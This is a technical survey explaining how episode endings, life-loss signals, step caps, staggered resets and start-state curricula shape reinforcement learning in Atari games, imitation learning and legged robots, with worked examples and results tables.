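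Losing a life can be part of the best policy in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and traps with very sparse rewards, although Roderick and colleagues wrote that such a game is hard to imagine. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes an agent that learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, since the game has no penalty for a lost life. A learner that treats lost lives as terminations can't discover such shortcuts, because it assigns zero value to whatever comes after a lost life. The researchers nevertheless ended this agent's episodes at the first death, because a bug in the emulated game blocks progress to the next level on the last life, and the agent often reached that point with no lives to spare.

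*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports scores on the same game for an agent given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. With randomness added to the game, the agent averaged 142.5 points with the life-loss signal and 1,127 without it, after 200 million frames. In the deterministic version it averaged 273.7 either way. The paper calls the evidence anecdotal, and the lack of any difference in the deterministic version is another reason for caution. Its explanation is that losing a life in this game, as in most games, is very different from starting again.

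Researchers have raised other objections to the signal:

- The state in which the next "episode" starts depends on how well the agent just played. Roderick and colleagues give the example of Breakout, where a good first life leaves fewer bricks for the second.
- The signal is specific to games with lives. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted the benchmark, which some of them had helped to create, to measure general ability with as little game-specific information as possible. They recommended ending episodes only at game over.
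- An agent may learn just to stay alive instead of scoring points, a risk that *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) points out for training that stops at the first lost life.

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made whether losing a life ends the episode a single setting in *Dopamine*, Google's software framework, and compared the two options over five runs each. Ending the episode when a life was lost improved scores in some of the simpler games but hurt performance in others, which they attribute to the agent's inability to learn the true consequences of losing a life. The choice could change reported scores dramatically, although less so for DQN, the algorithm Roderick and colleagues had tested. *Dopamine* leaves the setting off by default, whereas the published results for all four of its algorithms had used it.

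Two ways of handling a lost life are easy to confuse. With "terminal on loss of life", the episode ends and the environment resets. With "life information", the learner stores a termination but the game continues, so the agent still sees later parts of the game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two and tests life information on three games with its own DQN-based algorithm. It concludes that scores obtained with life information can't validly be compared with scores obtained without it. The paper's main results don't use life information, and its agent still matched or beat human experts in 52 of 60 games after less than 12 hours of training on a desktop PC, so a strong agent no longer needs the signal that DQN used in 2015.

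The same researchers also trained an agent on Super Mario Galaxy, where they subtracted 1 from the reward for each lost life and ended the episode when the agent ran out of lives or finished the level. An explicit penalty lets the designer choose how much a death counts, while ending the episode at death makes the agent lose all the reward it could still have earned.

### The end signal gives away part of the task

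An agent that earns the same positive reward on every step until it dies can learn only to stay alive. In many games, good play is mostly a matter of surviving. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) notes that a reward of +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout, because a player who keeps the ball in play keeps hitting bricks.

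"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested how far agents could get on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agent's only reward was the squared error of a network that tried to predict what would happen next. Because a squared error is never negative, an agent trained with the usual end-of-episode signal would have gained from surviving even if its curiosity was useless, so a good game score would have been weak evidence for curiosity.

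Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end signal. Their learner always bootstrapped from the next state, even after a death, so returning to the start of the game was an ordinary transition. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because a death took them back to an opening they had seen many times, where the prediction error was low. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life replaces an unusual pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar full wall.

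With the better of two ways of representing the screen, the curious agents collected more game reward than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Training used neither the score nor the end signal, so this result comes from curiosity and from the game restarting in a familiar place. The researchers add that game designers tend to reward players for reaching new things, which may be why curious agents often score well.

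### Survival bias in imitation learning

An agent can also learn from demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Researchers use several formulas for this reward, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of formula can matter more than the demonstrations.

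In adversarial imitation learning, the agent's reward is computed from $D$, a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Two common reward formulas are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. Because standard implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, an agent trained with the positive reward gains from every extra step, however little it resembles the expert, while one trained with the negative reward gains from ending the episode early.

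Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A looping agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal. The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looper's, so $D$ is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looper's, so $D$ is 2/3. The backward move never appears in the demonstrations and earns about 0. In base-10 logarithms, the first move earns 0.301 and the last one 0.477. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

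$$\text{expert: } 0.301 + 0.99 \times 0.477 \approx 0.77$$

$$\text{looper: } 0.301 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.301 + 0.99^3 \times 0.477 \approx 1.06$$

The looping agent earns more than the expert it is supposed to copy. With these rewards, the direct route would earn more only if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

In some tasks the bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated Hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot earned the same positive reward on every step and got no information from an expert. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and higher than a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the robot can learn a good deal about balance just from being rewarded for lasting longer. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an imitation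 method has learned from its expert.

The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the positive reward, the agent completely failed to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, but most rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent. Agents therefore commonly learn to end the episode early, before they have learned to imitate anything.

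Kostrikov and colleagues repaired this by letting the discriminator assign a reward to the state after the end. They added a marker to each observation that is 1 once the episode is over, and they included this final state in both the expert's data and the agent's. The return from the last step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \left(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots\right) r_{\text{after}}$$

where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the last step itself and $r_{\text{after}}$ is the learned reward for having finished. This has the same effect as paying the corridor robot its constant after it enters the goal, except that the amount comes from data. With the change, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks.

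The repair sends every ending to the same final state, so the learned reward doesn't distinguish success from failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises this objection for tasks with several kinds of ending. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the final state can acquire a large positive value, which an agent can then collect by ending the episode in some other way.

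### Endings used on purpose to mark bad states

Designers can also use the loss of future reward to shape an agent's behavior. Robot trainers commonly end an episode when the robot's body touches the ground. This discourages falls and keeps the training data from filling up with robots lying on their backs, a benefit that the 2018 character-animation system DeepMimic also relied on. Damage to a real robot outlasts the episode, but in simulation the agent loses only the reward that would have followed the fall.

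Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "constraints as terminations"), extended the idea from falls to more than 60 limits on a four-legged robot, such as the torque in each joint and the force of each footstep. The robot rarely breaks such limits all at once or completely, so they made the ending partial. For constraint $i$, let $c_i^{+}$ be the size of the current violation, $c_i^{\max}$ a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ a ceiling that the designer chooses. The probability of termination is

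$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The simulator does not reset the robot when this happens. The learner multiplies the current reward and everything after it by $1-\delta$, so the target for a value estimate becomes

$$y = (1-\delta)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')\,\bigr]$$

In code, the `terminated` flag now holds a fraction instead of true or false.

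Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so a policy that never violates the torque limit has a value of 100. If one joint exceeds its limit by half the recent maximum violation and the ceiling on $\delta$ is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.125$. A single violation lowers the value by about 12.5. Violating the limit this much on every step lowers it to $0.875/(1-0.99\times0.875) \approx 6.5$, because the losses compound.

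The method depends on rewards never being negative, which Chane-Sane and colleagues assume. If the robot earned −1 per step instead, a policy that never violated the constraints would be worth −100 and one that always violated them about −6.5, so the robot would learn to seek out the states the designer meant to forbid.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact account of what a constant does in this setting. Let $J(r)$ be the expected return after all the scaling, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Then adding a constant $\kappa$ to every reward gives

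$$J(r+\kappa) = J(r) + \kappa\,\Pr(\text{survival})$$

Survival here means reaching a random last step without a violation ending the episode first, where each step has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. The constant that ruined the corridor task now controls how strongly the agent should avoid violations. In a simulation of a human body with 90 muscles, the reward was 1 minus effort, and the 1 gave the agent an incentive to survive. The agent reached its most realistic gait after 21 million steps, while a specialised reference method took 90 million to reach about the same realism.

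The approach is a poor fit for limits that work like a budget, such as fuel or total exposure. The same paper shows that two policies can have the same survival probability even when one has a vastly larger total of violations. After a few severe violations, almost no future reward remains, so further ones barely reduce the agent's return. The approach also offers no guarantee about any single action.

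### What strict endings cost in exploration

As an alternative, Chane-Sane and colleagues tried cutting off all future reward at any violation, but the robot learned nothing and its total reward was 0. They got the same result from their own method when they set every ceiling to 1. They think this is probably because an untrained robot is always violating some limit, so it never receives any reward to learn from. Even if the robot met each of 60 limits independently on 90% of steps, it would meet all of them on only about 0.2% of steps.

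With partial endings, the robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, averaged over four seeds. A more complicated method for learning under constraints earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues set the ceiling to 1 only for collisions and foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised the ceiling from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so violations were penalized lightly while the robot was learning to walk and more heavily later.

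They then tested the policies on a real robot, the light four-legged Solo-12, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. One version of the method rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, and another made this a constraint. A third enforced the rules about walking style, such as holding the body level, on all terrain instead of only on flat ground.

| Training | Stairs, front | Stairs, sideways | Slope | High platform | Time over torque limit |
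|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style rules always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

*Success rates on a real robot, from Chane-Sane and colleagues.*

The first robot often would not walk onto the stairs sideways. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the second robot explored unsafe behaviour more readily because standing still also broke a constraint. It succeeded more often but exceeded its torque limits more than three times as much. The style rules were the most harmful. A robot can't climb onto a platform with its body level, so those rules penalized states that the task required.

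Later robotics papers have adopted the method, often for its simplicity. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses the same formula. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dropping the usual violation budget is valid only in special cases, but considers it sufficient for most robot control. *LoComposition* (2026), on energy-efficient walking, keeps constraints for the machine's operating limits and lets the gait develop without style rules, which avoids the trouble on the platform.

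Two papers from October 2026 describe advantages and a drawback of the rule that only the worst violation counts. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which trains a controller to catch and steady tumbling objects, gives two advantages: many small violations can't add up to an overwhelming penalty, and designers can add constraints without retuning the rest. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that breaking several limits at once is penalized no more than the worst violation alone. A robot already straining one joint badly therefore has little incentive to avoid straining the others.

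There is less evidence for two-legged robots. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) says that training under constraints is still an open challenge on humanoid hardware, and the humanoid example it cites uses adjustable penalties instead of ending the episode.

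## How long should an episode be?

With a longer step cap, an agent can reach states further from the start and collect rewards that arrive later. But its returns vary more, it is harder to tell which of its many actions led to the reward, and it can spend thousands of steps stuck in a dead end when a reset would have freed it. The best cap depends on how far away the reward is and how well the agent already explores.

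### How far random exploration gets

An agent that hasn't yet found any reward often explores by acting at random. Suppose the corridor has no pit and stretches endlessly in both directions. The goal is 30 cells to the right of the start, and the robot tosses a coin before each move. Let $x_i$ be +1 if move $i$ goes right and −1 if it goes left. If we ignore the goal for a moment, the expected squared distance from the start after $T$ steps is

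$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_1+\dots+x_T)^2\right] = \sum_{i}\mathbb{E}[x_i^2] + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] = T$$

Each squared move equals 1, and the products of different moves average zero because the coin tosses are independent, so the squared distance after $T$ steps averages $T$. The typical distance is therefore $\sqrt{T}$. With a cap of 100 steps, the robot usually ends up about 10 cells away, and getting ten times as far takes a cap a hundred times as long. If the robot keeps going in one direction, its distance grows in proportion to the cap.

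Now suppose an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or the cap, and the robot then returns to the same start cell.

| Step cap | Typical distance without a goal | Chance of reaching the goal | Arrivals per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 cells | 0.3% | 27 |
| 400 | 20 cells | 13% | 350 |
| 900 | 30 cells | 32% | 415 |
| 2,500 | 50 cells | 55% | 335 |
| 10,000 | 100 cells | 76% | 190 |

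*Approximate results for a coin-tossing robot whose goal is 30 cells away.*

The robot almost never finds the goal with a cap of 100 steps. It usually does with a cap of 10,000, but each failed episode then uses all 10,000 steps. In most of these failures the robot has wandered far to the left, and a reset would have put it back within 30 cells of the goal. A cap of about 900, the square of the starting distance, produces the most arrivals.

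Once the robot has learned to walk right, 30 steps are enough, so the best cap can change during training. Some developers, for example, gradually raise the turn cap for language-model agents.

### Longer episodes are noisier

Suppose the reward on each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, independently of the other steps. Without discounting, the return over $T$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. If a better first action adds a fixed amount to the return, a Monte Carlo learner has to detect that amount against this noise. The number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to $T$, and each episode takes $T$ steps, so making the cap ten times as long means the learner needs about a hundred times as many steps to evaluate the first action.

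Discounting limits how much the return's standard deviation grows with episode length. With a discount factor of 0.99, it never exceeds about $7\sigma$, however long the episode. But discounting also makes later steps contribute less to the objective, so there is less to gain from including them.

How much an agent loses by stopping early depends on how quickly the effects of its actions fade. *Parallel Policy-Gradient Methods for Parameter Optimization of Nonlinear Feedback Controllers* (2026) proves a bound for one class of control problems. The policy gradient is the direction in which a learner should adjust its policy. If the learner computes it from only the first $T$ steps, the error is at most

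$$C\,(T+1)\,c^{2T}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants and $c$ is below 1. With $c = 0.9$, doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 steps makes the bound about 19,000 times smaller, and beyond that there is almost nothing left to gain. In the corridor, by contrast, a cap of 29 steps removes the only reward there is.

### Dividing a fixed budget of steps

Developers often have a fixed budget of simulated steps and divide it into episodes of equal length. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) showed that equal lengths can be wasteful when later rewards are discounted. The learner gets as many samples of the last reward as of the first, although the last one barely affects the return. If the simulator allows resets at any time, the developer can stop many episodes early and use the saved steps to start new ones.

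Let $n_t$ be the number of episodes that reach step $t$, counting from zero. The estimate of the policy's expected return is

$$\hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} R_t^{(i)}$$

where $R_t^{(i)}$ is the reward at step $t$ in the $i$-th of those episodes. Each step's reward is averaged only over the episodes that got that far. The learner doesn't count the missing rewards as zero, and it doesn't need to bootstrap from the states where it stopped. As long as at least one episode runs to the full length $T$, and the lengths are fixed in advance, the estimate is correct on average.

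Poiani and colleagues then looked for the lengths that give the narrowest guaranteed margin of error, whatever the task. Their solution makes $n_t$ roughly proportional to

$$\gamma^{t}\,\sqrt{1+\gamma-2\gamma^{\,T-t}}$$

With a budget of 5,000 steps, a maximum length $T$ of 100 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, the usual method runs 50 full episodes. The formula instead gives about 250 episodes averaging 20 steps, which yield about 250 samples of the first reward and 19 of the reward 50 steps later. The advantage grows with the maximum length. For a given accuracy, the guaranteed saving is a factor of roughly $T(1-\gamma)$ when that is well above 1, or about ten for a maximum of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99.

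They tested the idea in learning by adding this schedule to an existing algorithm and applying it to releasing water from a dam, moving a two-jointed robot arm and managing a supply chain. At discount factors of 0.999 and 0.95, with five runs per setting, the schedule performed better than equal-length episodes. The improvement was larger at 0.95, as the theory predicts.

Because this schedule depends only on the budget, the discount factor and the maximum length, it stops episodes early even when all the reward comes at the end, which wastes most of the budget. Poiani, Metelli and colleagues (2024) therefore developed an adaptive method, RIDO, in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*. RIDO spends the budget in batches. After each batch, it uses the results so far to estimate how much the reward at each step varies and how it correlates with later rewards. It then concentrates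 the next batch on the steps that contribute most to the uncertainty.

In a navigation task with a reward near the end, RIDO and equal-length episodes were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the fixed schedule. In a control task where most of the variation came at the start, RIDO was more accurate than the other two. On the four-legged Ant, the three methods performed about equally with a discount factor of 0.999, but at 0.99 equal-length episodes were less accurate than the others. These experiments measured how accurately each method estimates the return of a policy that doesn't change. Poiani and colleagues left using RIDO to learn a better policy for future work.

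### Five minutes, thirty minutes or no limit in Atari

The Atari benchmark originally had a time cap because a few games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, an agent can learn to avoid losing points by never serving. Machado and colleagues later used a cap of five minutes of play, while most other papers of the time used thirty.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that these caps made scores hard to compare. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to playing time, so a thirty-minute score is about six times a five-minute one. Even when papers used the same cap, it could hide differences between agents, and this happens in more games as agents improve. For example, three leading algorithms had almost identical scores in Atlantis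 and Video Pinball because all were still playing when time ran out.

To measure the effect, Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow, which combines DQN with six improvements, and their own extension, Rainbow-IQN. They recorded scores after five minutes, after thirty minutes and without a time limit. On their scale, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the human world record, which they had for 58 games. They call a score above the record superhuman.

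| Agent | Measure | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Median | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow | Mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow | Superhuman games | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | Median | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Superhuman games | 0 | 1 | 4 |

*Scores as a share of human world records, from Toromanoff and colleagues.*

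Allowing longer episodes hardly changes the median score, because in a typical game both Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN stay far below the record however long they play. The mean rises much more, because in a few games the agents can keep scoring for hours. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none.

Other settings affected the median more than the cap did. Rainbow's published thirty-minute scores correspond to a median of 4.20%. The median fell to 2.61% under the settings Machado and colleagues recommend, which include randomly repeating some actions, allowing every joystick action and not ending episodes when a life is lost.

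Without a time limit, some Atari episodes never ended because a bug in the emulator could freeze the game, most often in BattleZone and sometimes in Yars' Revenge. After a freeze, more than 20 hours of random actions produced neither a reward nor a game over, and one such episode was enough to ruin a training run. SABER, a proposed standard for training and testing Atari agents, therefore ends an episode after five minutes without any reward and otherwise lets it run for up to 100 hours.

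The rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps collecting small rewards. In Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the level changes, the agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. The researchers saw similar loops in Kangaroo and three other games.

Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calls removing the cap unreasonable because an agent can circle endlessly in games like Kangaroo. Fan recommends a thirty-minute cap, which also favours agents that score quickly. That is reasonable if speed is part of the skill being tested. But Fan also compares agents with human world records, which Toromanoff and colleagues point out took people several hours to set. In games where the score depends on playing time, a capped agent may fall short of the record only because it runs out of time.

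By Fan's count, agents had broken at most 22 of the 57 world records as of 2021. The highest total listed on Papers With Code 2's *Video Games on Atari-57* is 24, by the agent from *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023). *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that this agent averages 76.67% of the world record, with each game capped at 200%, and found no agent above 80%.

More recent results have come from better networks and other kinds of policy. *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and Francois-Lavet, 2025) improved an existing algorithm's performance by 80% by changing only the network that processes the screen. In *Code to Control* (2026), game-playing programs written by language models outscored PPO on all six games tested when PPO was trained for 100,000 steps, and on three of the six when it was trained for 20 million steps.

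### When thousands of copies reset together

Robot simulators can run thousands of copies of a task at once, which makes long episodes easier to collect. Developers usually keep rollouts short to update the policy often. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) found that short rollouts can harm training when all the copies start and reset together.

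Suppose 512 copies of the environment have a cap of 200 steps and a rollout length of 5. The first update uses steps 1 to 5 from every copy, the second uses steps 6 to 10, and so on until all the copies reset after the fortieth update. Each update contains 2,560 steps of experience, but they all come from the same five-step stretch of the episode. While the learner trains on the end of the episode, it can forget what it learned about the beginning. A longer cap makes this worse. With a cap of 500, the opening steps come up only once every 100 updates.

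The remedy is to stagger the resets. Before training starts, the developer divides the copies into 40 groups and advances the groups by 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 195 steps. Every update then includes experience from all parts of the episode, with the same cap and rollout length. A copy that fails early waits until the next group is due for a reset, because resetting many copies at once is faster than resetting them one by one.

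Bharthulwar and colleagues first compared staggered and synchronised resets on a simple chain of levels. Each level lasted five steps, and the agent had to learn which of 20 actions was correct there. They trained PPO with episode caps from 50 to 500 steps. With staggered resets, performance stayed high at every cap, while with synchronised resets it fell as the cap grew. Training lasted only 150 updates, which at a cap of 500 is one and a half passes through the episode, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

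Results from the 200-step version support the explanation. With synchronised resets, the squared error of the value estimates jumped above 80 each time all the copies returned to the start. With staggered resets, it never exceeded 2.5. The agent's accuracy on each level fell below its previous best by an average of 0.21 with synchronised resets and 0.015 with staggered ones. Starting episodes at slightly random levels helped the synchronised version only a little.

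They then varied the rollout length in StackCube, a task in which a simulated robot arm has 100 steps to place one cube on another. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Rollout length | Steps, staggered | Steps, synchronised | Time, staggered | Time, synchronised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.2 million | 35.8 million | 16.6 min | 26.2 min |
| 16 | 17.2 million | 18.5 million | 15.3 min | 31.5 min |
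| 32 | 23.2 million | 24.1 million | 22.5 min | 30.0 min |
| 64 | 50.1 million | 50.5 million | 40.0 min | 41.1 min |
| 100 | 49.6 million | 49.6 million | 42.6 min | 43.2 min |

*Training needed to exceed a 75% success rate in StackCube, from Bharthulwar and colleagues.*

With rollouts of 100 steps, each update covered a whole episode and staggering made no difference. With rollouts of 8 steps, staggering more than halved the number of steps needed to reach the target. With rollouts of 4 steps or fewer, training did not reach the target with or without staggering.

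A fairer comparison uses each version's best rollout length. Staggering then reduces the number of steps by only about 12%, from 18.5 to 16.2 million. The shortest training time falls by about 40%, from 26.2 to 15.3 minutes, although the times for synchronised resets varied a lot between runs. At a rollout length of 32, the synchronised version had a slightly higher final reward, 0.79 against 0.75.

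With synchronised resets, adding copies of the environment stopped speeding up training on StackCube at around 1,024 copies, but with staggered resets it still helped beyond 6,000. Across ten runs per task, staggering also sped up learning in several other robot tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block to a target position.

Staggering the episodes made little difference for a walking humanoid. Bharthulwar and colleagues think this is because the robots fall at unpredictable times, so their episodes drift out of step anyway. Early resets don't always remove the benefit, though. Staggering still produced large gains in tasks where a robot hand regrasps or throws objects, even though many of those episodes end early because the hand drops the object or succeeds.

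## How does the starting point limit what an agent can find?

A robot that steps forward or back by coin toss in an open corridor will probably reach a distant goal if the step cap is long enough, because each wrong step sets it back only one cell. In other tasks, a single mistake erases all progress, and a longer cap barely helps. Starting some episodes closer to the goal can make these tasks easy.

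### A lock with twenty choices

Suppose a combination lock requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. The correct button moves the lock forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to position 0. The agent gets a reward only when the lock opens. An agent that presses buttons at random gets all 20 right with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, so it needs $2^{20}$ attempts on average, or about a million. Every reward before the first success is zero, so a learner that relies on rewards can't do better than guessing until then.

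Suppose the designer can set the lock to any position. Training starts at position 19, one choice away from opening, where a random press works half the time, so the agent needs two attempts on average. The designer then moves the start back to position 18, where the agent has to guess one new choice and already knows the next. Twenty of these stages take 40 attempts on average.

The gap is just as wide in button presses. A random attempt lasts about two presses, which makes roughly 2.1 million in total. With the moving start, a stage with $k$ choices left takes one wrong press on average and then $k$ correct ones, so the total is

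$$\sum_{k=1}^{20}(k+1) = 230$$

The total of 40 attempts depends on two generous assumptions, that the designer can put the lock into every intermediate position and that the agent learns each stage permanently from one success. If each stage took 100 successes, the total would rise to at most about 4,000 attempts, still far below a million. Unreliable choices are a bigger problem, because an agent that makes each learned choice correctly 90% of the time opens the lock from position 0 on only 12% of attempts.

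Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tested a learner on a task with the same structure, a walk along a cliff where any wrong step means starting again. With a fixed start, the training needed grew exponentially with the length of the walk. When they gradually moved the start backwards from near the end of the walk, it grew only with the square of the length.

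### Working backwards from the goal

Moving the start is an old idea. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces it to "learning from easy missions", a series of tasks that begin close to the goal and then further away. The designer of such a series has to know suitable intermediate states. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to generate them from a single example of the finished task, such as a key already turned in its lock. Their method repeats these steps:

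1. Reset the simulator to a known start, at first the finished task itself, and take 50 random actions. Every state along the way is a possible new start.
2. Train the policy from a sample of 200 new starts and 100 that were useful earlier. The earlier ones prevent the policy from forgetting.
3. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and explore outwards from those.

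An agent gets almost no reward to learn from if its success rate from a starting point is too low, and it has little left to learn there if the rate is too high. The method uses random actions to reach new starting positions because directly changing a robot arm's joint angles could put the arm inside another object.

Florensa and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to slide a ring onto a peg or insert and turn a key. A comparison learner that started from positions spread evenly around the goal succeeded on about 10% of ring attempts and 2% of key attempts, and only when the ring started on the peg or the key started almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, the arm succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. The comparison learner already had varied starts, so variety alone wasn't enough. A version of the curriculum without the selection in step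 3 also beat the comparison learner, but learned more slowly than the full method.

The method depends on random actions leading from the goal back towards the real starts. They don't in the combination lock, where a random press from position 19 either opens the lock or sends it to position 0, so the agent would almost never discover position 18. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) raises this problem for states that random actions rarely reach, and takes its starts from demonstrations instead. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, note that the generated starts can also be biased, so the policy overfits to them or the expansion slows down. They reduced the problem by training several learners in parallel and periodically exchanging value networks between them.

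### Starting along a demonstration

A recorded solution gives the agent intermediate states to start from. Salimans and Chen recorded one 15-minute game of Montezuma's Revenge, in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They rewound the game to correct mistakes and scored 71,500 points. They then started training near the end of the recording, and moved the starting point back a little whenever at least 20% of episodes matched or beat the recording's score from that point on.

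By the time the starting point reached the beginning of the game, the agent could score 74,500 points. It learned from the game's score and didn't have to imitate the recording, so it could outperform the recorded play. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they couldn't repeat it to see how reliable the method was.

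They failed to get the full method working on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. One difficulty was choosing how random to make the agent's actions. With too much randomness, the agent, like the 90% reliable agent at the lock, makes too many mistakes to get through a long game, but with too little it stops trying alternatives.

In *DeepMimic* (2018), simulated characters earn reward for matching a recorded movement, and each episode starts at a random moment in the recording. When learning a backflip, a character that can't yet land gets a lower return from jumping than from staying on the ground. Starting some episodes in mid-air lets it experience the rewarding part of the flip and practise the landing before it has learned to take off.

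The researchers removed the random starts and, separately, the rule that an episode ends when the character falls. Without that rule, every episode lasted 20 seconds. They tested all the policies from a fixed start and let the tests continue after a fall.

| Skill | Random starts only | Early ending only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.379 | 0.730 | 0.791 |
| Sideflip | 0.355 | 0.717 | 0.823 |
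| Spinkick | 0.358 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Walk | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

*Average return on a scale from 0 to 1, from DeepMimic. Most results come from one training run.*

Ending episodes at a fall more than doubled the scores for the three acrobatic skills. Without this rule, a character could end up lying on the ground and miming the movement. The benefit of random starts appears much smaller, but the scores understate it. Without random starts, the character never learned to flip in the air. It still scored 0.730 by making a small backwards hop and staying upright, apparently because this was similar enough to the recording. Walking needed neither technique.

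### Going back before exploring

Go-Explore finds a route without a demonstration or a known goal. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the method, and *First return, then explore* developed it further. The method's designers thought earlier agents failed because they could forget how to reach a promising area, or because random exploration could knock them off course on the way there. In the lock example, an agent that has reached position 10 once has to repeat ten correct choices before it can try anything new.

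Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of the states it has visited, with the actions that led to each. In Atari games it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats states with the same image as one cell. It then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Go back to that cell by restoring the saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each action has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the agent tends to keep moving in one direction.
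4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one is shorter or has a higher score.

At the lock, this cycle would also need about 40 attempts if it always chose the furthest position and tried one button at a time. It would work forwards from position 0 and need no reward along the way.

The exploration phase produces sequences of actions that work only if the game responds the same way each time. Salimans and Chen's agent had a similar weakness. Its average score fell from 74,500 points to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which uses the best sequences as demonstrations for a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method. In this phase, the game repeats actions at random, so the agent has to learn to recover from disturbances.

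| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore, cells from screen images | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge, no restored states | 97,728 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |
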